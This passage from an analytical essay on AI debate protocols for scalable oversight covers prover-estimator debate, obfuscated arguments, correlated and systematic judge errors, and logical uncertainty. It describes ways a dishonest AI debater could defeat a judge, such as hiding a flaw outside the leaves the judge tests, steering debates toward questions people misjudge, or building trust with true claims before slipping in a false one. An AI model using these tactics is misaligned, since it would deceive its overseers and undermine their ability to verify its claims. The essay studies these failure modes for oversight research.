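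| | Independent errors | A fifth of questions mislead all three |
|---|---|---|
| Two given sources agree | 82% | 82% |
| All three agree | 73% | 73% |
| Each source is right | 90% | 74% |
| The majority is right | 97.2% | 78.3% |

Reversing all three answers doesn't change which ones agree, so the two records look the same no matter how many questions they cover. To tell them apart, the judge needs the true answers to some of the questions or knowledge of how the sources work.

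Comparing sources in pairs can mislead even for some true answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of research papers can depend on one another even though no two of them are correlated. Suppose that either none of three papers is flawed or exactly two are, and that all four possibilities (none, or any of the three pairs) are equally likely. Each paper is then flawed half the time, and any two are both flawed a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. But the chance that at least two of the three are flawed is 75%, compared with 50% for independent papers.

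Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, worry about AI agents that study whether the next AI system is safe. Ten papers by these agents might all support the new system's safety while assuming the same theory of how AI agents behave. The agents share weights and training data, their human reviewers share biases, and the whole field shares methods. Selecting a few key papers would make the dependence easier to study, but people would then have to trust whoever selected them. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine correlated, uncertain results.

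This conclusion needs some care, because stability as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it already allows errors in the subclaims to be related in any way. If a false assumption makes most of Alice's papers wrong, and the judge can recognise it in each of them, Bob will find it quickly by sampling. An assumption that looks fine in every paper the judge reads is more dangerous, because the judge will confirm each sampled paper, and the rule "believe what most good papers support" will then lead from many correct rulings to a false conclusion.

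### Chains in which every link counts

Mathematical proofs are the clearest evidence against the hope that true claims usually have stable arguments. A proof normally needs all of its steps, and a mistake in one definition can invalidate pages of otherwise correct work.

The paper on prover-estimator debate is itself an example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier preprint, first posted in June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. The error came from the definition of stability, and Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed it. The corrected version is dated 23 July 2026.

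The old definition limited how wrong each subclaim's probability could be given the answers to other subclaims, while the new one limits how wrong it can be overall. The difference matters when errors occur together. If ten subclaims are all wrong together 1% of the time and otherwise all right, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong overall, but if the first is wrong, the other nine are certain to be wrong too. The new definition covers this case, which a limit on conditional errors would exclude. Specialists writing about hidden errors had overlooked this problem. The acknowledgements also thank Lean for rejecting Irving's "incomplete understandings" of earlier versions of the proof.

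Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the hope that a proof checker could handle mathematical claims, leaving debate for claims with plentiful but noisy evidence. But many practical claims seem to fit neither category, because their arguments need every step to hold and each step requires human judgement.

Legal arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count as stable, can fail because of a single mistake. A will may be valid only if the signature is genuine, the witnesses were present, the person understood what they were signing, and no later will replaced it. A court may have a dozen letters showing the person's state of mind but only one surviving witness to the signing. More letters won't make up for a mistake about the witness. We could refuse to trust such arguments, as Li and colleagues recommend, but a court still has to decide who inherits the estate.

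### What a translator knows

*Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (Christiano, 2020) describes knowledge that may have no compact argument to support it. In its example, a language model trains on large amounts of English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, with no translations between them and no bilingual speakers to ask. The model becomes fluent in both languages and probably knows a great deal about what Klingon words mean, but nobody can check its translations.

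Suppose one debater says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says it means "minor success". They can quote passages that use the word, but each passage is weak evidence, so people would have to average over many. To interpret a passage, people would also have to agree on what its other words mean, which may be no easier. The model may also not remember the passages it learned the word from. Christiano notes that someone who can translate between Spanish and English doesn't remember every document that taught them a word's meaning.

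Unlike a proof, this argument can survive individual errors. Suppose that 5,200 of 10,000 passages fit "great success" better and the rest fit "minor success". It would take 200 wrong labels to erase the majority. But the sensitivity is 5,200/200, or 26, compared with about 4 for a two-thirds majority. If each passage raises a similar dispute about another word, two levels have a combined sensitivity of 676 and five levels almost 12 million. The disputes may not form a tree, because the meanings of the other words may depend on "qapla". An argument can therefore tolerate many errors and still take too much work to debate.

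A reader suggested having each debater write a complete English–Klingon dictionary and having the judge decide which one helped more with a random passage. One passage would test many entries at once. The reply was that most knowledge of a language doesn't fit in a dictionary, and that the best measure of helpfulness is probably how well people can predict the next word. This leads back to learning the prior and its unsolved problem of finding a trustworthy text.

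Barnes thinks cases like this may be relatively rare. Christiano expected them to become more common as models learned things that no person knew, for example by writing code and seeing what worked. A model might recommend a business plan based on intuition. People could fall behind their competitors if they ignored the recommendation, but if they followed it, they could oversee the decision only by waiting for the results. I find Christiano's expectation more convincing for systems that learn mainly from experience, since they can learn a skill that way without acquiring explicit reasons for their judgments.

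### When the judges share the error

Even when evidence is independent, the people judging it may all misunderstand it in the same way. Asking more people helps only with random mistakes. If each person has a 40% chance of misjudging a question, independently of the others, the majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time, but if the wording misleads 60% of people, the majority will be wrong about that often.

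*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from AISI, proposes a rule that would partly protect against this. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then pick up to that fraction of the questions and replace the human answers to them with any he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives any such replacement. The post leaves open what happens when their computing power is limited.

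The fraction also depends on which questions we count. Suppose people misjudge one ordinary question in a thousand, and the misjudged questions all have the same unusual form. If Alice learns to steer half of her debates towards questions of that form, the judge will be wrong in half of her debates. We can observe which questions trained debaters reach, but we can't learn from this whether people answer them correctly.

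A reader of the post offered a pessimistic analogy. Suppose the human judge is replaced with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to that one, so Bob can change every answer that would help Alice and stay within his limit. The same could happen with a question about a narrow subject, where all the relevant evidence is a tiny part of everything people might judge.

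The reader also asked how to measure ε for questions with no known answers. One suggestion was to spend more on some questions, using larger teams of better experts, and compare the results. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. This sets the margin by what is useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

Experiments may also have made human judges look more reliable than they will be. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding. It found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, but this advantage shrinks as models improve.

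### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would take a broad sample of claims with known answers, ask honest debaters for their best arguments, and calculate how sensitive each argument is to errors at every level. The sample would have to include plans, legal questions and forecasts as well as textbook science, because an average over mostly easy subjects would hide the results for difficult ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving still list the question of when people can find independent evidence in practice as an open problem.

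Low sensitivity would not be enough if the judges or sources shared an error, so researchers also need to test whether debaters notice such dependence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI agents make predictions about sets of correlated events. They also suggest using research questions whose answers appeared only after a model's training data ended, and questions that are easy for an expert but hard for the people being tested. Both kinds of question have known answers but are not trivial for the judge.

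Pfau's proposed test deals with research judgement, where stable arguments may be hardest to find. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem X, but the judge can't, and they debate whether the proof uses another theorem, Y. Suppose X is the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and Y is the theorem that the sum of 1/p over all primes p grows without limit. A dishonest debater can correctly prove X from Y, since a finite list of primes would give a finite sum. The judge could check every line of this proof and still not know whether the textbook uses it. The honest debater has to explain why a textbook author would choose a different proof, such as Euclid's, which needs much less preparation.

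Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like here. An honest debater might mention the order of the chapters, the level of the readers and the length of each proof, but these reasons all depend on the same guess about what the author would find natural. Both debaters have read the proof and know the answer for certain, so if well-trained honest debaters still couldn't convince careful judges, the likely reason would be that they had no argument the judges could use. Success would be encouraging for questions of taste in mathematics, but researchers would still have to repeat the test in fields where no textbook contains the answer.

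## Whether safe verification needs a theory of logical uncertainty

If some true claims have only fragile arguments, people who want to use those claims must decide how far to trust an argument in which nobody has found a flaw. This seems to call for a theory of logical uncertainty, though it isn't obvious who would need the theory. The person who sets the payouts for a casino game needs probability theory, but the dealer needs only the rules, and a regular player may judge the odds well without studying theory. Similarly, the designer of a debate protocol might need a theory that the judge can ignore, and the debaters might need good credences without a theory of how to form them.

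### A judge who relies on chance

In the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues, nobody states a credence in any step of Alice's argument. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels of splitting, 4,714 runs catch a false claim at least 99% of the time, and this probability comes entirely from Bob's random choices. A step's validity is the same in every run, but Bob draws again each time. The protocol therefore replaces uncertainty about a deduction with uncertainty about a random draw, which ordinary probability theory handles well.

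The judge's credence in a claim should depend on how often such claims are true, as well as on the 99%. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 debated claims are true, and that Alice has a suitable argument for each of those. All 100 survive 4,714 runs, but up to 99 false claims may survive too, so a surviving claim has only about an even chance of being true. Doubling the number of runs squares the chance of missing a false claim. Only about one false claim then survives, and a surviving claim has a 99% chance of being true. A rough estimate of how often such claims are true is therefore enough, because doubling the runs makes up for a hundredfold error in the odds.

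The random draws can't replace all human judgement. Li and colleagues require that people can easily confirm that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct answer to the claim. If Alice makes an argument stable by voting over several pieces of evidence, somebody also has to know that the pieces are independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that no number of rulings on the evidence could confirm this. But a theory of logical uncertainty wouldn't settle whether two dam gates tend to jam together, because that is an empirical question.

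Nor would such a theory by itself get a judge past the lower bound on checking, which holds whatever the checker believes.

### What the debaters have to know

In the sampling protocol, Bob only has to work out how Alice's conclusion depends on her labels. Alice's task is much harder, because she can count on winning only if she can answer every subclaim in her tree correctly. If she is well informed but makes honest mistakes at the leaves, she could lose more runs than a liar would through a well-hidden lie.

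Prover-estimator debate requires the same of Alice, and it also requires good credences from Bob. He can in principle learn these through training, without anyone explaining why 90% is the right number for a given subclaim. A chess program can learn to estimate White's chances from the results of many games, even if its programmers have no theory of what it means for a fixed position to be 70% won. The protocol therefore needs training that produces good credences rather than a theory of logical uncertainty. Training has not yet achieved this, and in the experiment by Guan and Hou, the estimators hardly learned at all.

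### Where flaws are likely to be

Both protocols stay safe by not accepting sensitive arguments, even honest ones, such as an argument that rests on 50 of 99 papers. To accept such an argument, the judge would have to treat the failure to find a flaw as evidence that there is none. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely someone was to find a flaw if there was one, and judging this requires a credence about deductions nobody has carried out.

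Such a credence can exempt a judge from the lower bound, because the bound concerns only each checker's worst case, however likely that case is.

Suppose that an argument has 1,024 leaves, that exactly one leaf is false if the conclusion is false, and that πᵢ is then the probability that leaf i is the false one. A judge who tests a set S of leaves finds it with probability

Σ πᵢ, added up over the leaves in S.

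If the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 1,024 leaves, testing a hundred of them finds it 9.8% of the time. If the judge has good reason to think that 90% of such flaws lie in a hundred known leaves, testing those leaves finds the flaw 90% of the time. The theorem still holds, since the tests would miss a flaw in any of the other 924 leaves, but only 10% of false arguments have one there.

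Knowing how many flaws a false argument usually has can help just as much. The judge in this table starts at 50% and then sees a hundred clean tests:

| What the judge knows about false arguments of this kind | Chance of 100 clean tests if the argument is false | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One false leaf, equally likely to be anywhere | 90.2% | 52.6% |
| One false leaf, in one of 100 known places 90% of the time | 10% | 90.9% |
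| 102 false leaves 90% of the time and otherwise one, all equally likely to be anywhere | 9.0% | 91.7% |

But the prior has to be justified. If Alice knows which hundred places the judge will test and puts her flaw elsewhere, the tests provide no evidence, and the judge will report 91% when the right credence is still 50%.

The proof of the bound also gives a prior that doesn't help. If we draw the false cases in proportion to the weights that define fractional block sensitivity, no checker can beat the bound even on average. For a conjunctive argument, this prior makes the flaw equally likely to be in any leaf, which is what Bob believes when he faces an obfuscated argument. So the judge can't get a useful prior by asking the debaters where this argument is weak, and has to get it from knowledge of how false arguments of this kind arise.

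*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that protocols might exploit the natural distribution of problems, such as the one in the training data. Testing for primes shows how much this could help. A very large number chosen at random has about a 92% chance of having a prime factor below 1,000, so Bob could refute most false claims that such a number is prime by dividing it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000. None of these divisions would reveal that RSA-2048 is composite, because its makers deliberately multiplied two huge primes. Statistics about random numbers don't help with numbers that somebody chose to be hard. In a debate, Alice doesn't usually choose the question, but she does choose the subclaims, so statistics about questions help only if they also hold for her subclaims.

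One comment on that post finds hope in the fact that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with intervals of possible factors but may often be hard, in ways that people could recognise in advance. A reply describes a milder problem that seems common, in which Alice gives the best answer she has found so far, although she might know that more work would improve it. The judge can then give one debater more computing time and see whether the answer changes. This test would mislead the judge in the factoring case, because there is a huge gap between knowing nothing and finding a factor. A Bob with ten times as much computing time would still find nothing, which would look like evidence that there was nothing to find.

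Bob's secret test problems would measure more directly whether Alice can find this kind of flaw, but he can't always make them. The post's example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the puzzle is to find an input that gives a particular output, Bob can make one by choosing an input and computing its output. If the puzzle instead fixes in advance what the output must look like, he can't plant an answer without solving the puzzle himself. Even when Bob can make test problems, Alice may say she doesn't know the answers. That counts against her only if the test problems are about as hard as the real one, and according to the discussion under the post, nobody has formalised that similarity in a useful way.

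### Two standards for good credences

If judges need credences about where flaws lie, people also need a way to tell good credences from bad ones. The logical induction criterion is one standard, and the indistinguishability that Brown-Cohen and colleagues require of Bob is another. The first version of their paper, from June 2025, cites no work on logical induction, so this comparison is an inference from the two definitions.

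Under both standards, a reasoner with limited time doesn't need to know every answer. Its credences are judged by whether a limited class of critics can find anything wrong with them. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an endless series of groups of seven statements, where exactly three in each group are true but there is no easy way to tell which. A logical inductor learns to give the statements in each group probabilities that add up to about 3. Bob does much the same when he knows that one of ten subclaims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, for a total of 9.

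The resemblance is closest in how the two standards treat bias. Consider an endless series of claims that an efficient program can write out and that the axioms eventually settle. Let pᵢ be the logical inductor's price for claim i on day i, and let tᵢ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A critic gives each claim a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, for example close to 1 for claims priced above 90% and 0 for the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the critic's rule is efficient, varies continuously with the prices and never runs out of claims to pick, then the average bias

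Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

tends to 0 whenever it settles down at all.

To compare this with Bob's standard, take the test that multiplies the answer to a question (1 or 0) by a weight w(x). If h(x) is Bob's estimate and t(x) is the truth, indistinguishability then requires

| E[ w(x) · (t(x) − h(x)) ] | < δ.

Both formulas measure the gap between credence and truth on claims that a critic has picked. The logical inductor's average runs over time, while Bob's runs over the questions that might come up. The main differences are these:

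| | Logical inductor | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | Every trader within a fixed limit on running time | Tests that a given class of provers could compute |
| Questions | An endless series | A fixed distribution |
| Computing power | Absolute, usually polynomial time | Relative to the prover's |
| Guarantee | In the long run | On average, to within δ |
| How to get one | A known but impractically slow algorithm | A proof that a small enough estimator exists |

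Garrabrant and colleagues point out that logical induction would also work with traders limited to linear time instead of polynomial time, although the resulting market would have fewer good properties. But either limit is fixed in advance, whereas Bob's standard becomes stricter whenever the prover becomes more capable.

The two standards differ on rare kinds of claim. The logical inductor's formula divides by the total weight, so even if a critic picks only one claim in a thousand, the prices for those claims must still become unbiased in the long run. Bob's average covers all the questions, so with δ = 0.01 he could be completely wrong about every claim of a kind that makes up less than 1% of the distribution.

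The standards also differ in how they treat hindsight. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of claims in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every claim in a group is true if a certain remote digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each claim a probability of 50%, even though a billion claims in a row may turn out to be true. A logical inductor learns to assign 50% if the digits are unpredictable.

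Suppose Bob faces a distribution in which every claim depends on the same remote digit, and the digit is even, so every claim is true. A test that measures how often claims are true averages 1 on the real answers but 0.5 on answers drawn from his estimates, so he fails it even though his estimate of 50% is reasonable. The proof that a suitable Bob exists avoids this problem by using the true answers to correct his estimates, so the Bob it describes already has the answer.

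### Whether the estimator's standard is a small theory

Arguably, prover-estimator debate contains a small theory of logical uncertainty. It defines good credences for a reasoner with limited computing power, and its soundness proof depends on that definition. In this sense, the designers needed a theory, even though a judge using the protocol doesn't.

The single-digit example is evidence against treating indistinguishability as a theory of what to believe. Indistinguishability rates estimates by how they turn out, so it can reject the credence that anyone who hadn't computed the digit ought to have. Bob also can't use it to decide how much to change his mind when somebody proves part of a claim, as Zhang did for the twin prime conjecture, whereas a logical inductor's prices do respond to new theorems. Bob can meet the indistinguishability standard without being able to explain his estimates,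 and meeting it may be all the designer wants when training a debater.

Other designers have managed without any standard for credences. Li and colleagues use a linear program and Bob's random choices to prove their protocol sound. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* expresses the hope that debate protocols can do for AI training what cryptographic protocols do for computer security, with proofs that rest on explicit assumptions about which problems are hard. A cryptographer needs only to assume that no efficient program can find a secret factor, and doesn't need a credence about each interval that might contain it. Nobody has proved this assumption, so believing it still involves logical uncertainty. But it is a single claim that many experts can study for years, and a prover can't swap it for a more convenient one during a debate.

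Garrabrant and colleagues also expect scientists to find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate practical shortcuts to a method known to behave well in principle. This is a good reason to want a theory of logical uncertainty, but it does not show that safe verification requires one.

### One argument, judged once

Neither standard gives much guidance to a judge who must accept or reject a single fragile argument, with no series of similar ones to follow. Suppose a million questions are equally likely to come up, and Bob assigns 99% probability to a false claim on one of them. This adds less than one in a million to his average error, so he can still meet the standard.

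A judge who consulted a logical inductor would want to know how long to run it before trusting a price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can work this out in general. Suppose a program could take any statement and any price below $1 and give a deadline after which the statement's price stays above that level if the statement has a proof. The price of a statement without a proof settles somewhere below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether a given statement has a proof by searching for one while watching for a missed deadline, but no program can do this for theories as strong as ordinary arithmetic.

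A good track record doesn't close the gap either. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, whom they describe as checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting later ones, even when their proofs are far out of reach. Such trust is reasonable when the source is trying to be right. But a prover that wants to deceive the judge once could make a thousand true claims and then a false one. If the inductor's market prices the false claim at 99 cents, a trader who sells one share gains 99 cents. One such gain doesn't count as exploitation, so the market can still meet the logical induction criterion even if its price led the judge to accept the false claim.

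The sampling protocol protects a judge who faces a single claim if Alice has an argument within the sensitivity limit. For a single argument above the limit, the judge has to rely on knowledge of the subject. The 92% figure for random numbers came from number theory, without a general account of logical uncertainty, and experts in other fields may know as much about where arguments in their field go wrong. A general theory would be most useful where nobody has such knowledge or past cases to count. So far, neither logical induction nor the work on heuristic estimators gives a judge a way to decide, in such cases, what credence to give a claim that a prover has chosen.
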